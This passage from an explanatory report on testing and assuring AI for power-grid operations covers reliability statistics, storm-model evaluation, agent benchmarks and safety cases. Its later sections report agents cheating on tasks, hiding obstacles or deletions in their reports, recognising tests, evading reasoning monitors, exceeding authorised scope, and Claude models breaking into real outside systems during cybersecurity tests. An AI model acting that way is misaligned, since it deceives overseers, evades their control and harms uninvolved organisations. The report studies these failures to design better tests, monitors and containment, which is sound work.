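But the per-demand scale is wrong for this model, which acts many times a year. With ten storms a year and 100 decisions per storm, it makes 1,000 decisions annually. A failure rate of 1 in 900 decisions would mean roughly one dangerous command a year, or about one every 8,000 hours, which is far too frequent even for SIL 1. A rate of 1 in 10,000 would still fall just short of SIL 1. A developer who quoted the per-demand band could make the same evidence look thousands of times better than it is.

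To achieve a SIL, a system must meet the standard's requirements for how engineers design and check it, as well as the target failure rate. The failure-rate bands apply to a complete safety function, including its hardware and any independent protection. Guidance on AI in such functions is still in draft. BSI, Britain's standards body, describes the planned ISO/IEC TS 22440 series as a guide for developers who build AI into safety functions. The comment period on a draft of the third part, which gives examples, closed in April 2026, according to the ISO/IEC project listing.

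### Why testing alone cannot show very high reliability

According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for the final validation of SIL 4 software, but its own guidance recognises that such tests can hardly ever demonstrate the highest levels of reliability. Two 1993 papers made the classic case for this limit.

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a flight system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a system would run for about 10 billion hours on average, or more than a million years, before it failed. If testers ran 10,000 copies at once, they would still wait an average of 114 years for the first failure.

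Finding and fixing faults during testing does not solve the problem. Butler and Finelli took data from an experimental program and extrapolated its rate of improvement to the target. The programmers would have had to remove 23 faults, and finding the last one would have taken about 340,000 years. Butler and Finelli also rejected having separate teams write versions of the same program and deciding the answer by a vote among the outputs. The reliability calculation for this approach is valid only if the versions fail independently, and experiments had cast doubt on that.

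Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion using Bayesian statistics, in which an assessor updates a prior belief with evidence. An assessor who starts with no opinion and sees software run for 1,000 hours without failure should give it only an even chance of running for another 1,000. To be confident after that test that the software will run for a million hours without failure, the assessor would need to have been almost as confident before it.

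Repairs bring diminishing returns. In tests of one command and control system, the estimated mean time to failure rose 3.6-fold between the 40th and 130th failures, while total testing time rose almost twelvefold. The largest faults tend to be found early, so each later fault takes longer to find and repairing it improves the system less.

Both papers address targets such as one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, which few outage models would have to meet. Butler and Finelli's figures are more encouraging for systems that make few decisions. If a system received one input a day and a tester could run each case in a tenth of a second, testing to the same target would take about 1.3 years. They set this case aside because flight controls receive ten or more inputs a second. The storm-outage model is much closer to this case, since a computer can replay years of switching decisions overnight,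 but the developer lacks a supply of realistic storms that differ from one another.

### Prior evidence, simulation and limits on use

One reply to the 1993 argument is that there is always evidence besides testing, such as the developer's success with similar models or the good record of its methods. Littlewood and Strigini thought this evidence helps, but only a little. If a development method has succeeded ten times out of ten, an assessor with no other information should put the chance that the next attempt fails at 1 in 12, or about 8%. This estimate also assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, and nobody has a good measure of similarity for software.

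Simulation gets around the shortage of testing time. In their review of the debate, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) agreed that faster computers had made very extensive testing feasible. They argued that the doubt is then about the simulator and the test oracle, which is whatever decides if an answer was right. For example, if the phone masts in a simulator never fail, a system could pass a million simulated storms without being tested on the failure that matters most.

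Conservative Bayesian inference is a way to use prior evidence without exaggerating it. The assessor states only a few beliefs that the evidence supports, and the method then finds the most pessimistic conclusion consistent with them. In an example from *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022), the assessor is 75% confident that the failure rate is no worse than 1 in 100,000 and wants to show that it is below 1 in 10,000. The most pessimistic assumption is a 75% chance that the rate is exactly 1 in 100,000 and a 25% chance that it is just above 1 in 10,000. The odds that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 therefore start at 3 to 1. After n independent tests without a failure, the odds are 3 × e^(0.00009n) to 1, and they reach 19 to 1, or 95% confidence, at about 20,500 tests.

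That is a third fewer tests than the rule of three requires, but the saving comes entirely from the prior belief. An assessor who began at 50% would need about 32,700 tests. The reliability of the result therefore depends on the reasons for the starting figure, which may be weak for a new kind of model. Using a standard "neutral" prior doesn't solve this problem. *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (2020) cautions that such priors add unjustified assumptions and can make the result dangerously optimistic.

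Salako and Zhao also let the assessor doubt that the tests are independent. Confidence in the system then rises at first but eventually falls as failure-free results accumulate, because a very long run of successes can also mean that the test cases are too easy or that the oracle that judges the results is missing failures. After 100,000 simulated tests without a failure, for example, a tester should probably check that the simulator is working properly.

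Records from real operation can also provide evidence if they are detailed enough. Salako and Muhammad (2026) found in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* that logs which don't separate false alarms from misses can lead to dangerously optimistic claims, even when the assessor tries to use them cautiously. Their illustrative log has 50,000 decisions by a safety monitor, with two false alarms and two misses. The overall error rate is 1 in 12,500, but if only 500 of those decisions called for the monitor to step in, it missed 1 in 250 of the cases it was meant to catch.

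It can also be hard to tell from a log whether a decision was right. When a car brakes and there is no crash, that doesn't show braking was necessary, so someone has to reconstruct what would have happened if it hadn't braked. An electricity distributor would have the same difficulty whenever the model kept a power line switched off.

The remaining response is to claim less reliability for the system. Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 1993 that no method existed for validating the highest levels of reliability in complex software, and in 2011 they still held this basic view. They suggested that society could accept a less strict requirement for some systems, at least early in their use, if it openly treated this as a decision about acceptable risk. Salako and Muhammad describe a related proposal for driverless cars, in which early use is restricted and each period of safe operation justifies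 somewhat wider use. Similarly, the distributor could at first let the model operate switches only in moderate storms and on lines where no crew is working.

According to Littlewood and Strigini, some engineers regard failure probabilities for design faults as a waste of effort and a temptation to self-delusion, and prefer to insist on good engineering practice instead. Others have used the 1993 argument to defend certifying aircraft software without any such number. Littlewood and Strigini reply that good practice doesn't guarantee very high reliability, and that there is little hard evidence of how much each practice helps. A research report for ONR, Britain's nuclear regulator, concluded that no single method is enough to estimate software reliability accurately. The numbers still seem worth having, if only because an operator can compare a claim like "below 1 in 900, for storms like these"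 with the reliability it needs.

### Testing on unfamiliar storms

All these calculations assume that future storms will resemble the test storms. To see what happens when they don't, a developer can hold back data that differs from the rest, train the model without it, and measure how much worse the model does on the held-back data. *Data Leakage Inflates Generalizability of Power Outage Prediction Models* (Essus, Vatsavai and Rachunok, 2026) does this for the US East Coast.

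The study used weather and outage records for counties in 13 states from 2018 to 2023, and identified 28 dates on which at least 40 counties had unusually large outages. It trained the same type of model, a set of decision trees, in three ways. The usual test held back a random fifth of the data. Of the other two, one held back a whole state at a time and the other held back a whole event at a time. The table gives the average error in the number of customers without power.

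| Data held back | Model using weather records | Model using Prithvi WxC |
|---|---|---|
| Random fifth | 1,807 | 1,720 |
| One whole state | 2,186 | 2,530 |
| One whole event | 2,766 | 3,347 |

The weather-record model's error was 21% higher in unseen states and 53% higher in unseen events than in the random test. A random split understates a model's error because neighbouring counties have similar weather on the same day. If one county is in the training data and its neighbour is in the test, the model is tested on an example nearly identical to one it was trained on.

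Essus and colleagues replaced hand-picked measurements with the internal representation of the weather from Prithvi WxC, a large weather model from NASA and IBM. This version had lower error than the one using hand-picked measurements in the random test, but higher error in unseen events. A developer who relied on the random test, which is the usual one, would have chosen the version that did worse on new storms.

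Essus and colleagues also compared the models with a baseline that predicts the same average for every county. For unseen events, none of the models meaningfully beat the baseline at predicting the number of customers without power. When predicting the percentage of customers instead, they consistently beat it only for hurricanes. The comparison is a little harsh on the models, because the baseline used the average of the test data, which no forecaster would know in advance. But the study may also understate the problem, because when the researchers held back a state, the model could still learn from the same storm in neighbouring states. An unseen storm in an unseen state would probably be harder to predict than either test.

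Outage models may still be useful despite these results. Essus and colleagues used public county-level data, and they accept that a utility with detailed records of its own network may do much better. They cite a series of studies in Connecticut, Massachusetts and New Hampshire that drew on 373 storms. Those studies tested their models on storms held out of training and explained up to 80% of the variation in outages. *From Forecast to Action* (2025) describes a tropical cyclone model whose errors on four unseen storms were of the same order of magnitude as its errors on storms it had seen. This is only partly reassuring, because an error several times larger can still be of the same order of magnitude.

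The data to hold back depends on what the developer wants to claim. If a distributor will use the model in its next storm, the test should hold back whole storms, and if the model is for a new customer, it should hold back whole service areas. Holding back the latest years shows how fast accuracy decays as the network changes. Abubakkar, Debnath and Mia (2026), in *Interpretable Physics-Informed Load Forecasting for U.S. Grid Resilience*, trained a model of Texas electricity demand on data from 2018 to 2022, tuned it on 2023 and tested it on 2024 and 2025, with a separate score for extreme hours. The average error was 1.18%. But the training data included Winter Storm Uri, the February 2021 freeze that contributed to more than 200 deaths, so the test doesn't show how accurate the model would have been in such a disaster without a similar one in its training data.

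### Missing sensors and misplaced confidence

Data for held-out storms is usually cleaner than the data available during a live storm. Abubakkar and colleagues, for example, filled gaps in their weather records, fewer than 0.6% of the total, by drawing a straight line between the readings before and after each gap. This is sensible for research, but a control room does not yet have the later reading during a storm. A test on the filled data therefore cannot show how the system performs when a weather station stops reporting.

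A developer can test how missing data affects a model by deleting inputs from a past storm and running the model again. The deletions should follow the pattern of a real failure. Suppose a network has ten districts with 1,000 meters each. Deleting a random 10% of meters leaves about 900 reporting in every district, and the repair ranking will hardly change. If a phone mast fails and cuts off all 1,000 meters in one district, the loss is also 10%, but the model receives no readings from that district. The developer should record how much the ranking changes and whether the software warns anyone.

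A model that becomes less accurate in extreme weather is less dangerous if it also becomes less confident. Developers can check this by counting how often the true value falls inside the ranges that the model gives with its forecasts. A 90% range should contain it nine times out of ten. In *Bayesian Transformer for Probabilistic Load Forecasting in Smart Grids* (2026), the 90% ranges of a conventional neural network contained the true electricity demand only 58.3% of the time during Winter Storm Uri, so demand fell outside them about four times as often as it should have. The ranges of a model designed to express uncertainty contained it 88.9% of the time in the same storm. Developers need to check extreme weather separately, because ordinary days far outnumber extreme ones and a check on the whole year could have missed the first model's failure.

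### Weighting errors by consequence

Average accuracy can also hide how well a model detects rare damage. In the storm described earlier, 500 of the network's 20,000 line sections were damaged. The storm-outage model found 450 of them and raised 975 false alarms, so it classified 94.9% of all sections correctly. A program that always predicted "no damage" would classify 97.5% correctly but would be useless, because it would find none of the damaged sections.

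A better headline figure weights each error by the harm it causes. Suppose ten of the damaged sections are live lines lying in the street. The distributor gives a false alarm a weight of 1 for the wasted trip, an ordinary missed fault a weight of 20 and a missed live line a weight of 1,000. The developer has also produced a revised model that makes fewer errors overall.

| Model | False alarms | Ordinary faults missed | Live lines missed | Accuracy | Weighted cost |
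|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 975 | 49 | 1 | 94.9% | 2,955 |
| Revised | 700 | 36 | 4 | 96.3% | 5,420 |
| Always "no damage" | 0 | 490 | 10 | 97.5% | 19,800 |

Ranking the three by accuracy reverses their order by weighted cost. The revised model makes 285 fewer errors than the current one but misses three more live lines, and at these weights the extra misses outweigh the reduction in other errors.

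The operator and its regulator should decide the weights. Unlike the 1-to-10 grades in a failure mode and effects analysis, the weights have to be real ratios, so someone has to judge that a missed live line is as bad as 1,000 wasted trips. People will disagree about the ratio, but they may not need to agree on an exact figure. The current model is better if a missed live line is worse than about 180 wasted trips, and most people would probably accept that it is.

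Weighting errors by the size of the outage is simpler and already in use. *From Forecast to Action* reports error measures that are especially sensitive to rare, large outages. But the number of customers cut off is a poor guide to danger, because a hospital may count as one customer and a live line in an empty street may cut off nobody. The total can also be low even if the system serves one district badly, so the developer should calculate the weighted error for each district as well.

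The most serious errors are also the rarest, so the weighted figure depends on very few cases. The comparison here depends on one model missing one live line out of ten and the other missing four out of ten. If the models were equally good at finding live lines, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 30% of the time. Before rejecting the revised model, the developer should test both on live lines from many more storms.

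## Testing general-purpose models and AI agents

The storm-outage model does one job, so its developer can compare its answers with the damage storms actually caused. Suppose the distributor instead builds a repair assistant on a large language model rented from an AI company. The assistant reads damage reports, looks up lines on the network map, ranks the repairs and sends orders to the crews. It is an AI agent, a system in which the model works through a task in steps and uses software tools to act.

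The AI company may not know that anyone uses its model to repair power lines, so its tests probably don't cover that use. The distributor, or the integrator it hired, has to test the model for it, usually without access to its internals. Thapa and colleagues describe a similar mismatch in AI security research, which often assumes offline tests and transparent models, whereas operators run their services continuously and depend on products they cannot inspect.

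Language models are also less consistent than the storm-outage model. They usually choose each word partly at random, so the same question can produce different rankings, and so can a small change in wording. A mistake can also do harm before anyone notices, because the assistant sends the orders itself.

### Errors over many steps

If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it completes a 100-step job without error about 37% of the time (0.99^100 = 0.366). To complete 90% of such jobs without error, it would have to get about 99.9% of its steps right.

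Errors are often not independent, because some jobs are harder than others. Suppose the assistant makes mistakes only where the network map is wrong, which affects one job in ten, and that it gets 10% of its steps wrong on those jobs. It still gets 99% of all steps right, but it completes 90% of jobs without error and almost none of the rest. That is much better than 37%, but the failures fall on the same streets every time, and the developer would have to compare districts to see this.

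One error can also cause others. If the assistant confuses two substations at the third step, every later step may concern the wrong one. This makes failed jobs worse but doesn't change the chance of an error-free job, which depends only on whether a first error occurs. An agent may also notice its own mistakes. If the assistant caught half of its independent errors in time, it would complete about 61% of jobs correctly instead of 37%. Since a developer can't know these effects in advance, measuring success on whole jobs is safer than multiplying success rates for single steps.

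Two common measures summarise repeated runs of the same job. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (Trashchenkov, 2026) mentions pass^k as a measure of reliability. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time on every job has a pass@8 of almost 100% and a pass^8 of 43%. Pass@k suits a programmer who can keep trying until the code works, but an electricity distributor needs pass^k because it cannot take back a switching command.

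Comparing pass^k with the single-run success rate also shows whether an agent's failures are random or consistent. If the agent always succeeds on nine jobs out of ten and always fails on the tenth, its single-run rate and its pass^8 are both 90%. Running the agent twice and comparing the answers could catch many random failures, but not a failure that happens every time.

### What a sound test involves

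A test result applies to one version of an agent, which includes the model and its harness, the software that gives the model its instructions and tools. Trashchenkov ran four models in two harnesses, and all four scored lower in the second. GLM-4.6 fell from 0.78 to 0.44 out of 1. The second harness was made for editing code, so it suited the tasks badly, and each score came from a single run. Even so, a distributor that tested a model in one harness and deployed it in another would have little idea how well it would work. The tester should record the model, harness, instructions, tools and settings, and keep them the same throughout testing.

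The tasks should take place in a simulated plant, where the agent's actions have effects. If the agent sends a crew to a line that has no fault, the simulator should use up the crew's time and leave the other faults unrepaired in the meantime. The tasks should also include the problems that the hazard analysis found, such as late weather feeds and errors in the map.

Each task needs several runs and several wordings, preferably taken from real control-room messages with their abbreviations and spelling mistakes. Testing 20 storms with five wordings each and ten runs of each wording produces 1,000 runs. These cover only 20 storms, so applying the rule of three to 1,000 runs without a failure would greatly overstate the evidence.

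An agent's score should depend on what it did, not on how well it explained itself. Trashchenkov's benchmark, which covers 41 kinds of power-engineering task, recalculates the physics of each solution and gives no credit for the explanation. One agent reported a fault current a thousand times too small, an error that a fluent explanation could easily hide. The benchmark repeats a run only when something outside the agent failed, such as the network connection. If it also repeated runs in which the agent itself failed, the score would reflect the agent's best result out of several.

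The scoring program can be wrong too. In one of Trashchenkov's cases, three agents correctly identified the same faulty section of line, but the program marked them all wrong. The program had a bug that its own checks missed because the reference solution used the same code. Trashchenkov suggests inspecting the test first whenever every agent fails in the same way, though in another case the agents did share a real weakness.

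Some tasks should require the agent to stop or ask. For example, the meter readings might disappear, or two records might disagree about whether a crew has left a line. For each run, the tester can record where the agent should have stopped or asked, and whether it did. The tester should also count needless questions, because an agent that asks about everything would pass the test but create a backlog in use, like the one that stranded Waymo's cars.

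One such test, from OpenAI, measures whether a model exceeds its authorised scope when facing a difficult or impossible task. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, did so in 48% of cases, and the newer GPT-6 Astra did so in none. However, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

The agent's final report is also worth checking against its log. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) describes two tests in which the GPT-6.2 models failed to mention obstacles, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra did. If the repair assistant did this, a dispatcher might receive a ranking that looked complete without learning that one district's meter data had never arrived.

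### Language models on grid tasks

Grid engineers need to know which combinations of line failures would overload the rest of the network. *PowerAgentBench-SS* (Mylonas, Foti and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language-model agents could find the worst combinations in a simulated grid with 46 lines. There are 1,035 ways to lose two lines at once. An agent could check only 80 of these pairs with the simulator and had to report the 20 most dangerous. A hidden program scored the report, and a log recorded which claims the agent had checked.

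The researchers used eight versions of the grid, with different patterns of supply and demand. The table gives average results for four language models, a random search and a simple rule that checks pairs of heavily loaded lines first.

| Method | Pairs checked, out of 80 | Share of the 20 worst pairs reported with evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Simple loading rule | 80 | 52% |
| GPT-5.5 | 80 | 30% |
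| Qwen3.5 | 80 | 8% |
| Random search | 80 | 8% |
| Command-R-35B | 19 | 2% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 28 | 1% |

The best language model did worse than the simple rule, even though every agent had a tool that ranked pairs by loading. Command-R found 13% of the worst pairs but scored low because it submitted a report in only one of the eight versions. The task also allowed agents to adjust the grid to make it safer, but none of the language models tried.

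GPT-5.5's score had a standard deviation of 21 percentage points across the eight versions. The model seems to have run once on each, so the spread could come from differences between the grids or from the model's inconsistency. Mylonas and colleagues say one successful run is not enough for critical infrastructure, and their protocol allows for repeated trials.

They also define a false-safe rate, the share of dangerous cases missing from the part of the report the agent had checked. This is a good measure for safety work because it penalises leaving out dangerous cases. But in this pilot 52 pairs counted as dangerous and a report could list only 20, so even a perfect agent would have a false-safe rate of 62%. An operator using this measure should let the agent report every case it finds.

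GPT-5.5 did far better in Trashchenkov's benchmark in the same month. Running in OpenAI's Codex harness, it produced workable solutions to 40 of the 41 public tasks and all 41 newly generated ones. The two results are compatible because the tests were different. Trashchenkov's tasks involved networks of only a few nodes, and the agents could write and run their own code, while Mylonas and colleagues gave the model six fixed tools and a search too large to complete. A supplier could truthfully quote either result, so a buyer needs to know which test is more like the intended job.

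The repair assistant's job is perhaps closest to the hardest part of *PowerBench*. For this benchmark, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) generated two years of hourly readings and about 25,000 maintenance documents for 761 fictional grid devices. They asked nine language models 300 questions, allowing 50 tool calls and 300 seconds for each. An answer counted as correct only if every part was right.

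The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, averaged 74.2% across three types of question. It scored 85.0% when it had to follow one device's readings after an inspection and 88.9% when it had to reapply fault rules to a past event. But it scored only 48.7% when it had to compare several devices and find those furthest from normal, and most of the other models scored close to zero. Ranking repairs also requires comparing many pieces of equipment.

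In the logs, the models often found the evidence but still answered incorrectly. On the comparison questions, Kimi K3 found 69% of the sources it needed and 97% of its tool calls worked, yet it got only 2.7% of the answers right. On the fault-rule questions, about four fifths of Qwen3.8-Max's tool calls failed. Better tools could fix Qwen's problem but would probably not help Kimi much.

Both simulated grids are simplifications. Mylonas and colleagues modelled overloaded lines but not voltage, and Wang and colleagues warn that their scores do not predict accuracy at any particular utility. Newer models have also replaced those tested, so a buyer should treat the scores as out of date and reuse the test designs.

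### Models that recognise a test

All of this assumes that an agent behaves the same way in a test as it would at work. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes passages from the GPT-6.2 card in which OpenAI reports more signs that GPT-6.2 Astra recognised when it was being tested. In some tests, the card reports, the model was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. The worry is that an assistant could follow the switching rules in the simulator but break them in the control room.

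The opposite can also happen. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models performed in OpenAI's safety tests and in comparable real use. All six succeeded less often in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but describing the test's purpose did. Correct and false descriptions moved the success rate substantially in opposite directions. The gap was largest for the models that most often misidentified the test's purpose.

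So when a model recognises a test, its result may not carry over to real use, and the tester cannot assume whether that result is too favourable or too unfavourable. A distributor could remove obvious signs of a test, such as invented street names and unusually tidy data. It could also let the assistant propose orders during real storms, but not send them, and compare those proposals with the assistant's behaviour in the simulator.

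### Agents that cheat

Agents sometimes meet a target in a way that defeats the target's purpose, which researchers call reward hacking. If the distributor told its assistant to clear the repair list by midnight, the assistant might close fault records without sending anyone to fix the faults.

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the security company Gray Swan in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Across 25 scenarios, the rate ranged from 0.8% of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 4.1% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Grok 4.7 in 50.9%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one example, in which an agent that was supposed to free up storage space deleted a large file another team was still using and finished without reporting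 it.

An agent that cheats on 0.8% of tasks would cheat at least once in 100 independent tasks about 55% of the time, and one that cheats on 4.1% almost certainly would. These rates may overstate cheating in everyday work if Gray Swan chose scenarios that offer a tempting shortcut. The company keeps its test items private so that models cannot train on them, which is sensible but makes the choice of scenarios harder for outsiders to judge. The differences between models are still large enough to matter to a buyer.

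Cheating also inflates other test scores. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) checked the logs of 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. The models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average, but only 26.1% without cheating. Stricter instructions cut the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, although four models cheated more under some of the stricter wording. A rule against cheating is therefore worth including in the instructions, but the tester still has to read the logs.

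Asking agents about their own behaviour is a poor way to detect cheating. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that all five models it examined cheated in cybersecurity tests. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, the models called their behaviour wrong less than half the time when asked afterwards. AISI used another language model to review each agent's full sequence of reasoning and actions. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* treats the resulting figures as lower bounds because the reviewing model may miss some cases.

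A replay of a past storm is especially prone to what NIST calls solution contamination, in which an agent uses information that would not be available in the real setting. If the assistant can search the web or the distributor's archive, it may find out where the storm did damage and score very well. The tester should remove everything recorded after the moment the replay starts.

### Test agents that reached real systems

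In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests built by an outside partner. The test instructions stated that the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it open. The instructions also did not specify which systems the models were allowed to attack.

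The models responded differently to signs that the systems were real. Claude Mythos 5 kept describing its surroundings as simulated and uploaded a malicious software package to a public repository, and 15 systems installed it from there. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. An internal research model stopped once it realised that its target was real, but it carried on in most of the reruns that Anthropic started from points in that attempt. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

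Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures. After further analysis, it concluded that the models had also behaved badly by explaining away evidence that the systems were real and pursuing the task recklessly. Anthropic had not anticipated behaviour this severe from its pre-release checks. In a later simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. Anthropic is cautious about these figures because the newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly in this case, that their surroundings were simulated.

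These results may not apply directly to a repair assistant, because the models were instructed to carry out an attack and ran without their usual cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. But the configuration error could happen at any test site, and there were other kinds of containment problem that year. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) notes that OpenAI had disclosed a case in which several models broke out of an isolated test environment. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that in a separate British test, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online after the testers had deliberately given it internet access.

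### Keeping tests away from live plant

A distributor's test site may receive live meter readings, share passwords with the control room or run on the same network. A switching command that the assistant treats as simulated could endanger a repair crew if it reaches a real switch. The site should have no route to a live controller. If the test needs live readings, they can arrive through a one-way link. Someone should check the separation before each series of runs, since Anthropic and its partner both believed that their tests were offline.

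Written instructions cannot replace a barrier, because nothing compels an agent to obey them. Trashchenkov makes this point about keeping agents away from the scoring program, and it applies even more strongly to a substation. Telling an agent that everything is simulated may even make matters worse if the barrier fails, since it gives the agent a reason to ignore signs that equipment is real. It seems better to use the same written limits in the test as in live operation, including a list of the systems the agent may touch. Such limits do have some effect. When Anthropic reran parts of the Opus 4.7 incident with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead significantly less often.

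The test site also needs a monitor that can block commands while the agent is running. Anthropic found that its new blocking monitors reliably caught the behaviour in these incidents. A different monitor that reviewed the models' reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the surroundings as simulated. For a switching agent, the monitor should probably judge each command by the equipment it would reach, whatever reason the agent gives.

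The distributor should keep complete logs after the test ends. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 records and missed the Opus 4.6 incident, which happened in January but became known only in August. The agent also needs a way to abandon a task it cannot complete within its limits, and the tester should try that function before the first run.

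## Deciding on release and reassessing after changes

By the end of testing, the distributor has a list of hazards, error rates for each district and an upper limit on how often the storm-outage model would send a dangerous command. It then has to decide what the model may do. It could use the model to rank repairs but not to operate switches, or let it operate switches only in moderate windstorms. The developer must decide whether to sell the model and for what uses.

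### Claims, evidence and doubts

An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Engineers often call it a safety case. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) traces the idea to disasters such as the Windscale reactor fire of 1957 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) breaks a safety case into claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the model never puts current into a line while a crew is handling it". The evidence might be test results or inspection records, and the argument explains why they support the claim.

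Engineers use the term "defeater" for a doubt that could overturn part of the case. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) describes two kinds. A rebutting defeater is evidence that a claim is false, such as a finding that the model detects only 25% of the damage in a district where it was claimed to work as well as elsewhere. An undercutting defeater shows that the evidence doesn't support the claim, although the claim may still be true.

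Bloomfield and Rushby also want evidence to discriminate between a claim and its opposite. One measure they discuss compares the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, P(e|c), with the probability if it is false, P(e|not c):

weight = [P(e|c) − P(e|not c)] / [P(e|c) + P(e|not c)]

Suppose the claim is that the model finds damage equally well in Hillside and Riverside. Because residents' reports hide the difference, the model might have a 90% chance of passing a test against them whether or not the claim is true. The test's weight is then (0.9 − 0.9)/1.8, or zero. If the model would pass a check by patrols on random streets 80% of the time when the claim is true and 10% when it is false, that check's weight is 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78. Bloomfield and Rushby don't usually recommend putting numbers on these judgements, but even without numbers it is useful to ask how the test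 would have turned out if the model were biased.

### A case for the storm-outage model

The main claim might be that the model is acceptably safe for ranking repairs and operating switches on this distributor's network in windstorms with gusts of up to 100 km/h. Hawkins gives five ways to respond to a doubt: rebut it, change the system or the argument, show why the evidence deserves confidence, rely on a practice that the operator will maintain, or monitor for the problem while the system is in use. The table applies these responses to six supporting claims.

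| Claim | Evidence | Doubt | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| No command puts current into a line while a crew is handling it | 30,000 replayed decisions without such a command | They come from only 300 storms and may support a limit of only 1 in 900 | Change: add an independent limiter |
| The model finds damage equally well in every district | Tests against completed repairs | It misses 75% of the damage in the tenth district | Change: correct the model, or rank that district's repairs another way |
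| The network map is accurate | Survey of randomly chosen lines | The survey may be out of date | Confidence: records of who checks the map and how often |
| Nobody can loosen the model's limits during a storm | Design documents | A dispatcher under pressure might try | Rebuttal: tests show that the control room cannot change them |
| Crews register on a line before touching it | Training records | Busy crews may skip this step | Operation: random checks during storms |
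| Staff know when a storm exceeds the tested conditions | Tests of the warning on past storms | A wind gauge may stick | Monitoring: compare each gauge with its neighbours |

The distributor cannot accept this case yet, because the second claim is false until someone fixes the tenth district. Some of the other evidence, such as the random checks on crews, will exist only once the model is in use. Even if all six claims held, the main claim would follow only if the six claims together covered every serious hazard. Bloomfield and Rushby would make this a separate claim, with its own evidence from the hazard analysis. They allow some doubts to remain, provided that someone has examined each known doubt and consciously accepted it.

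Lee and colleagues note that AI developers often argue that a system is no worse than the existing one, which may never have been formally certified. The argument is fair for repair ranking, since the distributor will have to rank repairs somehow. But if dispatchers already send crews to Riverside last, a model that does the same is also "no worse", so the comparison should cover each district separately.

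### Arguing towards the desired conclusion

The people who write an assurance case usually want the system to pass, so they may look for evidence that it is safe and overlook evidence that it isn't. The best-known example of this confirmation bias is probably the safety case for the Royal Air Force's Nimrod aircraft. A Nimrod caught fire in the air over Afghanistan in September 2006, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems and a defence ministry team had drawn up the safety case, with QinetiQ as independent adviser. *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009) found that the safety case had missed the key dangers and called it "virtually worthless as a safety tool".

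Leveson, who co-wrote the STPA handbook, has criticised safety cases on similar grounds. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2020) accept that confirmation bias is a credible objection, but deny that engineers always write safety cases after development is over.

Hawkins's remedy is for the developers to challenge their own argument at every level before they add the next, and to record each challenge and its answer. People who did not work on the case then review it. Bloomfield and Rushby also suggest writing a counter-case, a full argument that the system is unsafe.

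*Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) reviews 46 papers and concludes that teams inconsistently document defeaters, which are doubts about a case. This can give false confidence in the case and makes it hard to audit. The paper's standard card records who raised a doubt and why, where it applies, how the team dealt with it, what risk remains and what should prompt a reassessment.

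There is little evidence yet that these remedies work. Hawkins illustrated the method on a simplified insulin pump, and Gohar and colleagues tried their cards on two case studies but did not test them with users. The counter-case seems the most promising because it makes someone responsible for proving the system unsafe. At the distributor, that person could be an experienced line worker. Appointing an outsider is not enough by itself, since the Nimrod team had one.

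### Safeguards outside the model

Some safeguards can work even when the model is wrong. A limiter, for example, is a simple device or program that checks each command against fixed rules and blocks any that break them, such as a command to energise a line where a crew has registered. It makes no predictions, so engineers can test it much more thoroughly than the model.

A fallback is a simpler method that takes over when the model fails or a storm exceeds the tested conditions. CISA and its partners advise operators to set performance and safety thresholds at which they will return to non-AI systems. For repairs, the fallback could start with a fixed list of hospitals and other priority sites, then take other faults in the order dispatchers learn of them. That order would bring back the reporting bias, so the distributor should use it only briefly or send patrols to districts that report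 fewer faults. Dispatchers also need to practise using the fallback.

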